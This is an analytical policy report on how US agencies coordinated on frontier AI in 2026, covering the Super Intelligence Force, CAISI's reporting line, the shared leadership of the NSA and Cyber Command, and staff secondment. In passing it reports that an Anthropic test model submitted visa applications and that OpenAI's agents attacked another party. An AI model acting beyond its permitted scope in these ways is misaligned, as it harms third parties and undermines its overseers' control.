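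The National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, coordinates the agencies' cybersecurity work. The science adviser, Michael Kratsios, heads the Office of Science and Technology Policy, which deals with research and much of civilian AI policy. He also co-chairs the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST), which has up to 24 members from industry, universities and government, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Launches PCAST to Restore American Leadership* (2025).

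"AI czar" is an informal title for the person who leads AI policy for the President. No law defines the job, so its power depends on what the President assigns. Trump's first czar was the investor David Sacks, formally the Special Advisor for AI and Crypto. In a January 2025 order, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119*, Trump told Sacks, the science adviser and the national security adviser to jointly review everything agencies had done under Biden's revoked 2023 order on AI. But the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances AI Education for American Youth* (2025) shows that when Trump set up a task force on AI education that April, the science office's director chaired it and Sacks was only a member.

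White House officials are sometimes parties to a dispute. Cairncross had opposed Commerce over who should test models and had helped halt CAISI's reports, so the department could hardly have treated him as a neutral mediator. Only the President and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, were senior enough to overrule both sides.

### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced a new coordinating body, the Super Intelligence Force, on social media on 4 October 2026. According to Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), it reports to Trump and Wiles and is meant to coordinate federal efforts to keep the United States ahead in AI. It also deals with companies, infrastructure operators, consumers, public interest groups and religious organisations. The name doesn't refer to a new kind of system, but comes from an executive order of 29 September, the White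 House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), in which Trump told agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in official communications where the law allows.

Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs the Force. STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026) notes that he became director only on 3 August, after working as a federal prosecutor in New York and chairing the Securities and Exchange Commission. Eastern Eye's *Trump’s AI power move* quotes him calling AI "both an opportunity and a threat".

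Clayton also took over the role of AI czar. *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that this put an intelligence chief in charge of discussions about domestic technology and economic policy. Unlike Sacks, Clayton can call on the intelligence agencies' staff and classified information. But his legal powers as intelligence director don't extend to civilian departments, so he still needs Trump's support if Commerce or the Treasury disagrees with him.

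He has three vice chairs, the Hindustan Times reported:

- Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission
- Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering
- Scott Kupor, director of the Office of Personnel Management

Kupor's inclusion makes some sense because Trump had already made his office responsible for recruiting a reserve of outside AI experts. The other two could make companies wary, since Ferguson's commission was investigating AI companies and Michael's department was in court defending its exclusion of Anthropic. Michael is also building the Force's system for companies to report incidents, so Anthropic would be reporting its own failures to an official in the department that had blacklisted it.

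Members of the Super Intelligence Force include Vice President JD Vance and Defense Secretary Hegseth. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) also lists Treasury Secretary Bessent. Sacks and former Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice are outside participants. The Hindustan Times says the Force will work with agencies including the Pentagon, the Justice and Homeland Security departments and the Federal Trade Commission. The newspaper doesn't mention the Commerce Department, but its list may be incomplete.

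### The charter and the report

The Wall Street Journal and Politico saw a copy of the Force's charter, according to UA.News' *Trump announces US Super Intelligence Force*. The charter's subjects include biosecurity, the water supply, finance, energy, transport, agriculture and emergency services. The Force has 120 days to report on standards for advanced models, the harm that too much regulation could do, and AI's risks, including those to cybersecurity and civil liberties.

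The charter also has the Force consider whether the law should require AI companies to tell the government about security breaches, hacks and attempts to get round their models' safeguards. Some of those alerts could be automatic. The wording, as reported, leaves unclear whether this would cover cases like OpenAI's, in which a company's own agents attacked someone else. The Force's leaders evidently want to hear about such behaviour anyway. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that their first case was an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. In mid-October the leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification" or "inadequate corrective action".

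It is less clear what legally created the Force. There seems to be no published executive order or memorandum establishing it. El Cronista's *What is Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence Force’?* points out that Trump's post set no timetable and did not indicate the Force's authority. Trump signed two executive orders on 29 September, but Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) describes one as changing terminology and the other as overhauling a government website. In November, the White House told the Associated Press that Trump had formally established the Force, but did not identify a document.

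The charter is the most likely candidate. Members formally adopted it at their first official meeting on 15 October, and Stan counts the 120 days from that date. The report would then be due on 12 February 2027. If the count runs from Trump's announcement instead, it would be due on 1 February.

### Work since October

At that first meeting, the Force commissioned a separate report on AI risk from the President's council of science advisers (PCAST). It will cover cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and other technology with both civilian and military uses, and "model control and accountability". AIP, which covers science policy, reported that Sacks and Kratsios would co-chair the council and that its new members seemed more narrowly focused on developing technology than earlier ones. Sacks had reportedly campaigned against the first draft of Trump's June order on testing.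 The council's members should understand how companies build models, but they may be less inclined to recommend limits on them.

Clayton and Cairncross also lead a working group on the White House accord, the voluntary agreement that six AI companies signed on 29 September. In October, El Cronista found nothing that gave the Force a role in enforcing it. But CNA reported that by 3 December members had met the companies to follow up and set dates for the promised controls.

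| Date | Event or deadline |
|---|---|
| 29 September 2026 | Six companies sign the accord |
| 4 October | Trump announces the Force |
| 15 October | The Force adopts its charter |
| 5 November | The Justice Department announces its own AI task force |
| 3 December | Members of the Force meet the six companies |
| 31 December | Companies are due to have an internal safety team and an external auditor |
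| 31 January 2027 | Companies are due to have minimum standards for internal controls |
| 1 or 12 February | The Force's report is due |

The companies also said they would "aim" to have independent board committees review their compliance by 31 January. The Force's report is due at most 12 days later, so the Force will have almost no evidence of whether the controls work. It may be able to say which companies hired an auditor, but probably not what the auditors found.

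At the December meeting, officials and companies also repeated the government's view that AI companies' recent discoveries about cryptography posed no "immediate and widespread threat". Joint statements like this are a modest benefit of coordination, because without them a bank worried about its encryption could hear one answer from CISA and another from the Treasury.

The Justice Department's task force deals with foreign states, international criminals and fraudsters who might compromise or misuse American AI. Its leaders, Stanley Woodward and Stephen Weiss, report to Attorney General Todd Blanche, according to Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). Blanche said the task force would make it easier to work with Clayton. The task force also gives the Force a partner that can prosecute people, which the Force doesn't seem able to do.

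### CAISI's line to the White House

CAISI formally remains part of the Commerce Department, despite a request that its staff report informally to a White House office. The Associated Press, which revealed the request in November, didn't identify the office, and the White House didn't answer specific questions about CAISI.

Critics fear that officials could alter or mute CAISI's findings to suit the technology industry. For example, White House officials who had promoted the accord as proof that companies could police themselves would have a reason to delay a CAISI finding that a signatory's model gave amateurs usable instructions for making a toxin. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists said she hoped nonpartisan or bipartisan experts would set policy at such institutions.

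Amos Toh of the Brennan Center argues that by appointing Clayton and Michael, the administration is treating model safety as a national security matter that needs secrecy and executive discretion, at the expense of consumer protection, privacy and civil rights. Ferguson's role is some evidence against this, since consumer protection is part of his agency's job. But two of the Force's four leaders come from defence and intelligence, and none comes from the department that tests commercial models.

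White House officials had already stopped most of CAISI's publications in June without a reporting line, so the new arrangement may matter more for who hears about a finding first. If CAISI staff take a bad result to the White House before the Commerce Secretary knows about it, he will find it harder to defend them or argue for publication.

Others told the Associated Press that being closer to Trump could give CAISI more prominence and perhaps more money. Greater prominence is plausible, since CAISI's tests seem to have had little influence on the June restrictions and a direct line might have put its results in front of the decision-makers. However, the administration is also encouraging companies to hire outside evaluators. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights and technology group, asked what role that leaves for government testing.

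CAISI needs money. If each specialist cost $400,000 a year with equipment, its $10 million allocation would pay for 25 people and nothing else. Its British counterpart's budget is about eight times as large and would pay for roughly 200. The White House can ask for more in the President's budget, but only Congress can provide it. Members who want to see CAISI's findings might be reluctant to fund an office whose results go mainly to the President's staff.

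### Trahan's objection

Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, told CNN that the Force lacked a durable strategy authorised by Congress. Her fellow Democrat Josh Gottheimer asked whether it would produce concrete protections or was a public relations exercise, according to the Hindustan Times. UA.News relays a Politico report that the White House hadn't told several influential Republican senators about the plan beforehand, so the Force started with less support in Congress than it might have had.

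Trahan is right that a president can easily abolish a White House post. In 2018, Trump's national security adviser eliminated the post of cyber coordinator. Congress responded by creating the Office of the National Cyber Director in a defence act. Trump vetoed the act because he objected to other parts of it, and Congress overrode the veto in January 2021. He now relies on that office for much of his AI policy.

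Rebuilding what an earlier administration set up also takes time. Eastern Mirror's *Donald Trump signs AI order to boost cyber defence* reported that, after Trump signed the June order, Democratic Senator Mark Warner said the administration had to redo "something it hastily dismantled in its first year".

Durability matters little for a 120-day study, however, because the Force could finish its report and dissolve. Clayton has said the Force will consider what Congress could do, so its work might lead to a law. But Trump has ruled out federal AI regulation, and according to a White House account that Bloomberg cited, the first meeting didn't discuss any new laws or rules. The Democratic majorities elected in November could write a bill, but they would need Trump's signature or enough Republican votes to override a veto.

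The objection is strongest for incident reporting, which has to work for years. The Force warned companies without stating a penalty. Officials could use contracts or export licences to punish a company that hid an incident, but the company would have to guess how likely that was. In Nguyen and Horowitz's assessment of Trump's June memorandum, Nguyen argues that writing a policy into law turns it into a "clear, credible commitment". A law on incident reporting could set the deadline and the penalty, and limit how officials use the information. Michael could house his reporting system in the Pentagon, where it might outlast the Force, but a later administration could still close it without asking Congress.

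## One official in two posts

If the Pentagon runs the reporting system for AI incidents, its staff will still have to persuade CISA, CAISI and other agencies to act on companies' reports. Governments can avoid some of this persuasion by putting one person in charge of two organisations. That person has the legal powers of both, can see the secrets of both, and can settle disagreements between them without negotiating.

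Suppose one agency wants to keep quiet about a new model's hacking capabilities while it studies them, and another wants to warn power companies. Two agency heads might argue for weeks before taking the dispute to someone more senior, whereas one person running both agencies could decide the same day. But more senior officials might not learn of the dispute, which makes a bad decision harder to catch.

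Sharing a leader has other drawbacks. A person who runs two organisations has less time for each, and may favour the one whose work is more familiar or whose superiors have more influence over promotion. When that person leaves, both organisations lose their leader and the personal link between them.

### Permanent, personal and temporary arrangements

The damage from a departure depends on why one person held both posts. Sometimes a law or standing policy joins them, so the next holder gets both. For instance, the admiral in charge of the Navy's nuclear reactors also has a post in the Energy Department. Staff can build routines around this arrangement because they expect it to continue.

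A president can also combine two posts for a particular person, as Trump did when he made Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence (DNI), also his AI czar. This works well if the president trusts the official, but the next director might not inherit the second role, so agencies have less reason to change their procedures to suit the arrangement.

Other officials hold a second post only until someone else can take it, as the head of NIST was doing at CAISI in November 2026. A stand-in can keep an office running and may have full signing authority. But staff and companies know that a permanent head could reverse the stand-in's decisions, so they may wait before committing to anything that takes years.

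### How the NSA and Cyber Command came to share a leader

General Joshua Rudd holds the most important double post for frontier AI. He directs the NSA and commands US Cyber Command, the military organisation that defends the Pentagon's networks and attacks those of adversaries. He is also the National Manager for national security systems and chief of the Central Security Service, which connects the NSA with the armed services. When the Senate Intelligence Committee asked which of the four roles mattered most, Rudd replied in *Additional Prehearing Questions for Lieutenant General Joshua M. Rudd* that they were equally important.

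The NSA and Cyber Command have shared a leader since 2010. The new command had little of its own, so the NSA lent it staff, equipment and other resources (Congressional Research Service, 2025). General Keith Alexander, who had run the NSA since 2005, became the first commander. Officials intended the arrangement to be temporary, according to MeriTalk's *Rudd Vows Review of NSA-CYBERCOM Tie*, but it has lasted 16 years.

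In 2016, Congress told the President to make Cyber Command a full combatant command, on the same level as the commands that run American operations in the Pacific or the Middle East. The law, in the U.S. Code as *Unified combatant command for cyber operations*, does not require the commander to direct the NSA as well. Having one person hold both posts is therefore a standing policy, although Congress has made it difficult to end.

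The Pentagon has a similar arrangement at a lower level. One officer directs the Defense Information Systems Agency, which runs important parts of the department's network, and also commands the Cyber Command unit that leads the network's defence. In the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Advance Policy Questions for Lieutenant General Joshua M. Rudd, USA*, Rudd wrote that each organisation benefits from what the other can do.

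### Attempts to separate them

President Obama's administration considered separating the two posts in 2013, after Edward Snowden leaked details of the NSA's surveillance, but decided against it. Three years later, Obama (2016) supported the split in *Statement on Signing the National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2017*. He argued that Cyber Command had needed the NSA's expertise when it was new but had since matured, and that each organisation should have a leader who could concentrate on it. He proposed to separate the posts in phases so that the NSA could keep supporting the command during the transition.

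The act Obama was signing made it harder to split the two posts. Section 1642 barred the Defense Secretary from ending the arrangement unless he and the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior military officer, certified that a split would not create unacceptable risks to Cyber Command's military effectiveness. MeriTalk reported that Congress also wanted Cyber Command to have its own command systems and tools before any split. Obama complained that these conditions were bureaucratic and would slow decisions about a fast-moving threat.

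The certification, as Obama described it, gives more weight to the military side. It covers the harm a split might do to Cyber Command, but not the harm that keeping the posts together might do to the NSA. The DNI, who oversees the NSA's intelligence work, does not have to sign it.

In December 2020, during the last weeks of Trump's first term, Pentagon officials proposed splitting the two posts. General Mark Milley, then Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, had not given the required certification, and the proposal lapsed when the new administration took over. The need for Milley's signature as well as the acting Defense Secretary's probably helped preserve the arrangement, because the acting Secretary had too little time to overcome resistance.

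Joseph Dunford, a retired general and former Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, led a 2022 review of whether one person should hold both posts. Rudd told both Senate committees that Dunford's group had found the arrangement to be in the nation's best interest. The full review does not seem to be public, so outsiders can't see how the group weighed spying against military operations. Much of what the public knows about the review comes from generals who held both posts or were seeking them.

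Congress added another protection for the shared leadership in December 2025. The new defence act bars the Pentagon from spending money to "reduce or diminish" the responsibilities, authorities or "organizational oversight" of Cyber Command's commander. The Record's *Trump signs defense bill allocating millions for Cyber Command* reports this wording and says it effectively preserves the arrangement. It is less clear than a direct ban on separating the two posts. Rudd told the Senate Intelligence Committee that a split would not change the responsibilities of either post, and a lawyer could quote him to argue that the act allows one. An opponent could reply that the commander would lose his oversight of the NSA.

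At his confirmation hearing in January 2026, Rudd called the arrangement "a very effective construct" but promised to keep reviewing it, which Senator Tommy Tuberville, a Republican, urged him to do. By late April, less than two months after taking office, he was praising the arrangement without mentioning a review. In *Posture Statement of General Joshua M. Rudd, USA*, Rudd (2026) told senators that it let him make decisions "at the speed of war". He knows more about the arrangement than most people, but he has an interest in keeping both jobs.

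### Choosing between spying and attacking

The case for one leader is strongest when the NSA and Cyber Command want to use the same target differently. For example, the NSA might secretly gain access to a foreign navy's server and be able to read the navy's plans for as long as nobody notices. If Cyber Command used the same access to shut the server down, the navy would look for the intruder and the NSA would probably lose its source.

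Officials call this a "gain/loss" decision. Rudd considers such decisions one of the main reasons to have a single leader, because he is accountable to the Defense Secretary for military results and to the DNI for intelligence. He told the Senate Armed Services Committee that separate leaders might have to negotiate over problems that one commander now resolves, and that the delay would help adversaries.

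He is probably right about emergencies. But preparing an attack on a well-defended network can take months, which would give two leaders time to agree on when to give up a source. Their superiors could also set rules for common cases and decide the hardest ones themselves.

The committee seemed worried that the NSA was losing too much. In its written questions, it described Cyber Command as "often" gaining access to targets from the NSA in ways that destroyed their value for intelligence, and asked about the NSA's budget and staff subsidising the command. These were questions rather than findings, but committee staff have access to classified information and presumably had a reason to ask. Rudd promised to weigh the risks to intelligence rigorously. He said he didn't know the detailed finances but understood from Dunford's review that the organisations now had clear procedures for repaying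 each other.

Another of his answers weakens the case for a shared leader. Rudd was then deputy commander of US Indo-Pacific Command, which has no authority over the NSA, and he described the NSA's support for it as excellent. If the agency can serve that command well without sharing its leader, it could presumably serve Cyber Command that way too. The comparison is imperfect because Cyber Command works in the same foreign networks as the NSA and could accidentally expose the agency's spying.

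### Workload and the NSA's reorganisation

Rudd accepted that the combined job was demanding, but said senior staff at both organisations managed daily operations. Both organisations are large. The NSA is thought to employ more than 30,000 people, according to Infobae's *La Agencia de Seguridad Nacional de Estados Unidos inicia una histórica reestructuración* (2026), which carried a Washington Post report in Spanish. Cyber Command controls nearly $4 billion of the Pentagon's budget.

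In September 2026, Rudd began to reorganise the NSA around five missions: AI, China, cybersecurity, combat support and global intelligence. A former official told the Post that each mission's head would in effect have the powers of an NSA deputy director. That could leave Rudd with fewer daily decisions, but he would also have to keep five powerful subordinates in agreement. *NSA plans major reorganization with new AI, China and cyber centers* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that the changes were due to start in October.

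The plan may also be evidence that the NSA is leaning towards its military work. Rudd made his career mainly in special operations and had no experience in cyber warfare or intelligence, according to The Record's *Cyber Command, NSA nominee Rudd advances to Senate floor*. Matishak (2026) reported in *Thorough reorganization at NSA will create five 'mission centers'* that the plan aimed to get intelligence to battlefields faster. However, the NSA has long had a duty to support combat, and a director without a second post could have made the same changes.

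In *Former NSA chief Nakasone says agency overhaul is ‘probably needed’* (Otto, 2026), Paul Nakasone, who previously held both posts, said the overhaul was probably needed to deal with faster cyber threats and competition in AI. But he warned that its success would depend on good execution and on a workforce under growing pressure from retirements. Matishak's sources said that Rudd and his deputy knew the rapid changes would "break things". The sources could not say how the reorganisation would affect relations with Cyber Command.

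### Who can check the person in charge

Rudd answers to both Defense Secretary Hegseth and Clayton, but neither supervises everything he does. Inside the Pentagon, the Under Secretary for Intelligence and Security oversees the NSA, while an assistant secretary for cyber policy oversees much of how Cyber Command organises and equips its forces. The chief information officer has authority over some of the NSA's cybersecurity work.

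Congress divides its oversight too. If Cyber Command shut down the foreign navy's server, the armed services committees might hear about a successful operation and the intelligence committees about a lost source. Neither would see the whole decision unless their staff shared information. If Cyber Command and the NSA had separate leaders, an NSA director who had objected could at least tell the intelligence committees.

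Cyber Command's founding statute provides one safeguard. It doesn't authorize the commander to conduct any activity that would require notice to the intelligence committees if the Pentagon carried it out as intelligence work. He therefore can't use the statute to avoid notifying them by calling an operation military.

Both Senate committees also examine anyone nominated for the double post. The Armed Services Committee approved Rudd by voice vote and the Intelligence Committee approved him by 14 to 3. The disadvantage is that a delay in confirmation affects two organisations. Senator Ron Wyden, a Democrat on the Intelligence Committee, held up the nomination over Rudd's experience and his understanding of limits on surveillance, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump NSA, Cyber Command Pick Confirmed by Senate After Holdup* (2026).

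In April 2025, Trump fired General Timothy Haugh, who held both posts, and the NSA's deputy director, Wendy Noble (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Lieutenant General William Hartman was then acting head of both organisations for almost a year, until the Senate confirmed Rudd on 10 March 2026 by 71 votes to 29. The posts stayed together, so the formal link survived, but Haugh's dismissal had left both organisations without a permanent leader. If Trump had signed his order on classified model testing a year earlier, Hartman would have had to set up the system without knowing how long he would run it.

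### Judging AI models and using them

Rudd's posts give him three different interests in a powerful new model.

| Post | Main job | Role in AI |
|---|---|---|
| NSA Director | Foreign electronic intelligence and cybersecurity | Decides which models are "covered" under the June order; oversees the AI Security Center |
| National Manager | Protecting national security systems at every agency | Can order emergency protection for a system that AI-assisted hackers threaten |
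| Commander of US Cyber Command | Defending Pentagon networks and attacking adversaries' networks | Uses AI in cyber operations |

Having one person in all three posts could help a great deal after an alarming test result. Suppose the classified benchmark shows that a model can break into a firewall protecting military networks. As NSA Director, Rudd could find that the model is covered. He could then order other agencies to protect their classified systems and tell his own forces to secure the Pentagon's. Three separate officials might need several meetings to do the same, and each would first need permission to see the result.

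The same test would also show Cyber Command a way into any adversary's network that used the firewall. Rudd is responsible for closing security holes, but also for forces that may want to keep some of them open. He told senators in April that the command was using AI for work including "collection, detection, exploitation", and described a growing number of pilot projects, many of them already affecting operations. *NGA official takes top AI job at Cyber Command* (Graham, 2026) reports that Ronzelle Green replaced Reid Novotny as the command's head of AI in September.

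Rudd's power to label models adds to the conflict. If he reads the threshold broadly, the NSA could get early access to more unreleased models. Cyber Command would benefit if the unpublished limits on that access let its staff use them too. No public evidence shows that Rudd has changed a decision to favour Cyber Command, but outsiders would probably not find out if he had.

His answers to the Intelligence Committee give some idea of his priorities. Senator Mark Warner asked how he would ensure secure use of AI, given Hegseth's aggressive timetable for adopting it. Rudd first promised to "embrace and accelerate" adoption, then turned to encryption, access controls and monitoring. Warner pointed out that military commands sometimes cited their missions as a reason not to follow the National Manager's security directives. He asked whether security would come first when the two conflicted, and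 Rudd answered "Yes" without elaborating.

That promise would be hardest to keep if Cyber Command itself asked for an exception. Rudd's previous command sought and received exceptions or extra time under such directives, so these requests are evidently routine. The Committee on National Security Systems, which gained more power over standing rules in June, is a useful outside check on them, but Rudd still makes the decision about covered models himself.

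Congress has given the work of protecting AI a firmer place inside the NSA. Warner noted that a law for fiscal 2025 had formally authorised the AI Security Center. The centre's duties include issuing guidance on protecting AI from theft by foreign governments. In January, it was part of the NSA's cybersecurity directorate. Under Rudd's reorganisation, it could stay there or move to the new AI mission. This matters because the head of the AI mission may be under more pressure to deploy models than to find reasons to delay them.

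Rudd could also reduce the conflict by asking an NSA official with no role in Cyber Command to recommend whether each model is covered, and by recording his reasons whenever he disagreed. He would still make the final decision, but inspectors and congressional staff would have the recommendations and his reasons for rejecting any of them to examine.

### The Director of Defense Intelligence

The Pentagon official who supervises the NSA also works for two superiors, the defense secretary and the Director of National Intelligence (DNI). In May 2007, Defense Secretary Robert Gates and DNI Mike McConnell agreed that the Pentagon's under secretary for intelligence would also serve as McConnell's Director of Defense Intelligence. Congress had created the DNI's post less than three years earlier to lead the intelligence agencies, but several of the largest, including the NSA, remained in the Defense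 Department. The agreement gave McConnell an adviser who already oversaw those agencies for Gates.

Gates, McConnell and the under secretary, James Clapper, had known one another for years. In 1992, Gates was running the CIA, McConnell the NSA and Clapper the Defense Intelligence Agency. Gates was letting a senior subordinate work partly for someone else, which is easier when you trust both people. Gates's predecessor, Donald Rumsfeld, probably would not have made the same agreement with Clapper, because the two had clashed over how much authority the DNI should have over the Pentagon's agencies.

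Their friendship therefore probably explains why the agreement came when it did, but it can't explain why the arrangement has lasted, since all three men left office long ago. In his January 2026 answers, Rudd still described the under secretary as Director of Defense Intelligence and the DNI's principal adviser on the subject. Later officials had good reasons to keep the title even if they barely knew each other. The DNI needs information about the Pentagon's agencies, and the Defense Secretary gives up little because the under secretary remains part of his department. The second post also adds much less work than commanding a second large organisation would.

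However, a title can survive after people stop using it, and there is little public evidence of how often the under secretary now settles disputes between the two sides. Trump's AI memorandum created many occasions for him to do so. The Defense Secretary and the DNI are both among the leads for six of its eleven tasks with deadlines, including those on buying, securing and testing models. The under secretary could also help resolve whether Hegseth or Clayton should sign a waiver that lets the NSA use an excluded company's model. He couldn't overrule either of them, but he advises both and could bring them the same proposal.

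## Deputies and staff drawn from other agencies

Agencies can also work together by lending staff to another organisation. These staff see its work every day and can influence decisions before they are made. An agency can lend dozens of specialists, whereas only a few people can run two organisations at once, so secondment suits work such as model testing, which needs many kinds of expert.

### From liaison officer to deputy

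Suppose CAISI wants the NSA's help testing a model's hacking skills. An NSA liaison officer at CAISI would take the request to the agency and bring back an answer. A secondee would join CAISI's testers for a year or so and write some of the tasks under a CAISI manager. An embedded team would bring its own leader and equipment and run part of the test itself. An integrated deputy from the NSA could tell CAISI's own staff to rerun the test.

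The table lists these forms from least to most control by the visitor over the host's work. The terms are typical, but agencies can negotiate others.

| Form | Who pays | Who writes the appraisal | Whose data the person sees | Can the person commit the home agency? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liaison officer | Home agency | Home agency | The home agency's, plus whatever the host shares | Yes, if the home agency has delegated the power |
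| Secondee | Home agency, often repaid by the host | Usually the home agency, with comments from the host | The host's, as the job requires | Usually not |
| Embedded team | Usually the home agency | The team's leader or the home agency | Both agencies' | The leader can, within agreed limits |
| Integrated deputy | Either agency | Usually the home agency, with a strong say for the host | Most of the host's | Only with the home agency's approval |

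A liaison officer has the least power inside the host agency but may be the most useful person when the host needs a commitment from the home agency, because the officer still speaks for it. Which agency appraises a secondee matters most when the two agencies disagree. If an NSA secondee thinks CAISI should publish a finding and the NSA disagrees, she may hesitate to argue for publication when her NSA manager decides whether she gets promoted.

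The Super Intelligence Force's three vice chairs resemble integrated deputies, except that each also has a demanding job elsewhere. The experts that agencies lend to CAISI's TRAINS Taskforce are more like secondees, though the terms of these arrangements don't seem to be public.

### A diplomat at Africa Command

In February 2007, President George W. Bush told the Pentagon to create US Africa Command, which took over American military activities on the continent from three other commands. A senior State Department diplomat became one of its two deputies, with the title Deputy to the Commander for Civil-Military Activities. Other military commands had liaison officers from civilian agencies, but Africa Command wanted civilian officials in management and staff jobs throughout its headquarters.

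Those jobs were hard to fill. The Pentagon first imagined that about 125 people, a quarter of the headquarters staff, would come from other agencies, then cut the goal to 52. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in *Defense Management* (2009) that 13 were in place by 1 October 2008, the day after the Pentagon declared the command fully operational. That was about 1% of the 1,356 approved posts.

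The main obstacle was that the State Department had too few people. The Pentagon repaid the other agencies for salaries and expenses, but it asked the department to fill 13 mid-level posts, in addition to its two senior ones, when the department was 25% short of mid-level staff. Pentagon officials had also created the posts before asking the department what it could spare, and they had no power to make it send anyone. Some officials and aid groups feared that the command would militarise diplomacy and development, and GAO warned that these fears could limit the department's support.

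By June 2010, the number of embedded officials had risen to 27. But GAO found that the command wasn't using some officials' expertise and still wasn't fully including other agencies' views early in its planning. Late involvement can waste a secondee's skills, because a diplomat who first sees a plan after military officers have finished it can object but has little chance to shape it.

Southern Command, which covers Latin America, had similar trouble getting enough people from other agencies. It had organised its headquarters to make working with them easier, but GAO found that weaknesses in this structure initially hindered its large military response to the 2010 earthquake in Haiti. A structure that works well for consultation may need different rules for emergencies.

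### The drug task force in Key West

Joint Interagency Task Force South, based in Key West, Florida, is the best-known American success at combining staff from different agencies. It tracks drug smugglers by sea and air so that law-enforcement officers can arrest them. The task force belongs to Southern Command, but the director who took over in 2022 was an admiral in the Coast Guard, which is part of the Department of Homeland Security. In Diálogo Américas' *JIATF South Gold Standard for Interagency Cooperation*, he described it as home to military, law-enforcement, intelligence and foreign partners.

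*Joint Interagency Task Force–South* (Munsing and Lamb, 2011), a study by two researchers at the Pentagon's National Defense University, examines why the task force worked so well and whether other agencies could copy it. According to the study, the task force coordinated the disruption of about 220 tons of cocaine in 2009, compared with 40 tons for the rest of the US government.

The task force's predecessor, which the Pentagon set up in 1989, relied mainly on military staff and a few liaison officers. No military service would spare an admiral or general to lead it, so a Coast Guard admiral came out of retirement to do so. Each day he had to request the ships and aircraft he needed for the next 24 hours. The Coast Guard, the Customs Service and the Drug Enforcement Administration kept control of whatever they sent and could abandon a mission at any time. Drug agents were reluctant to share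 intelligence that might expose an informer. Military staff often classified their own intelligence instead of sharing it.

In 1994, the White House drug policy office replaced an earlier counter-drug body with a task force that agencies were supposed to staff together. Customs at first filled only eight of its 22 posts, and some of the people it sent lacked the necessary security clearances. For several years the task force disrupted less cocaine than its predecessor had in 1992. It became a model for other agencies only in about 2003, and was soon disrupting four times as much cocaine a year as its predecessor had at its peak.

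The Pentagon's contribution of flight hours fell by 68% and of ship days by 62% between 1992 and 1999, so more resources can't explain the improvement. Munsing and Lamb give more weight to how the agencies worked together. At first the task force had concentrated on spotting shipments, which gave police agencies little reason to join. Its leaders broadened the job to cover everything from a drug's production to the smuggler's conviction. Convicted smugglers could then become informers, and their tips led to more seizures.

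Agencies still owned their ships and aircraft and could withdraw them, but they let the task force direct them during an operation. When it was time to board a suspect's boat, control passed to the Coast Guard, which could make arrests. An agency could veto any operation that might expose an informer whose intelligence it had supplied. This veto probably made agents more willing to share what they knew.

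The liaison officers at Key West were senior enough to commit their agencies. One of the task force's leaders recalled, "We never spoke to Washington." The officers also held important positions in the task force, which gave them some of a deputy's influence over it.

The task force rewarded agencies for helping by letting them take the credit for seizures and prosecutions, which advanced their staff's careers and justified their budgets. It avoided publicity itself and for years had no public affairs officer. Congress provided separate money for counterdrug work, and the Pentagon kept the task force's share in an account that other organisations couldn't use.

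GAO recommended that Africa Command seek formal commitments from agencies to provide staff, but the task force's leaders in Key West avoided such agreements for ships and aircraft because they thought paperwork would lead agencies to promise less. They could do without them because, under a national plan, agencies already had to coordinate with the task force, which had sole responsibility for tracking smugglers in its area. Even so, the Coast Guard sometimes had to send its ships elsewhere, as it did after Hurricane Katrina. A testing team that needs a particular chemist in a particular week would probably be better off with a written commitment.

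The task force was also lucky. A man who had organised shipments for the drug lord Pablo Escobar became an informer in 1999 and proved so useful that law-enforcement officials built a separate team around him. The FBI agent who ran that team had once lived next door to the task force's director and trusted him to protect the source. Munsing and Lamb nevertheless think others can copy the task force's success. They relied heavily on interviews with people who had worked there and may have overestimated the importance of their own management. But the study is more convincing because many of the same agencies had failed for years before 2000, when they cooperated on weaker terms.

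### Borrowing people to test AI

Measuring whether AI testing is working is harder than counting tons of cocaine. Counting completed evaluations would reward testers for doing many quick ones. A better measure might be the share of testers' serious findings that developers fixed before release. CAISI could calculate this share if companies reported their fixes, and could publish it without describing any flaws.

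CAISI has found it harder to share credit with the agencies that lend it staff since White House officials halted most of its publications. If a weapons laboratory lends CAISI a physicist for three months, the laboratory's director may want to show Congress what the physicist achieved. Without a public report, CAISI could at least send the relevant committees a classified account of her work and write a letter for her personnel file. The letter would take little effort and would give her home agency a reason to count the work towards promotion.

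CAISI could also borrow staff the way the drug task force borrowed ships. The Energy Department would keep employing the physicist and could recall her in an emergency, but CAISI would direct her work during the test. The President could tell agencies to agree to this arrangement. The Energy Department would probably also want to be able to veto the release of anything she revealed about weapons, as drug agents could veto operations.

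Some agencies may have few specialists to lend. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *America's Military Is Racing to Integrate AI* cites reports that the Defense Department can't reliably identify which of its staff have AI skills or which jobs need them. The Treasury is a joint lead for the classified hacking benchmark, but it may need to borrow experts itself. Horizon Launchpad's *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government* found little public information about which Treasury offices would lead the department's AI work or how much they could do.

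Slow security clearances add to the shortage. An investigation for a high-level clearance often takes months, while the June order on model testing provides for at most 30 days of early access. An expert who applies when a company offers its model will probably miss the test. Many secondees can avoid this delay because they already have a clearance from their home agency, though nuclear weapons work may require a different one.

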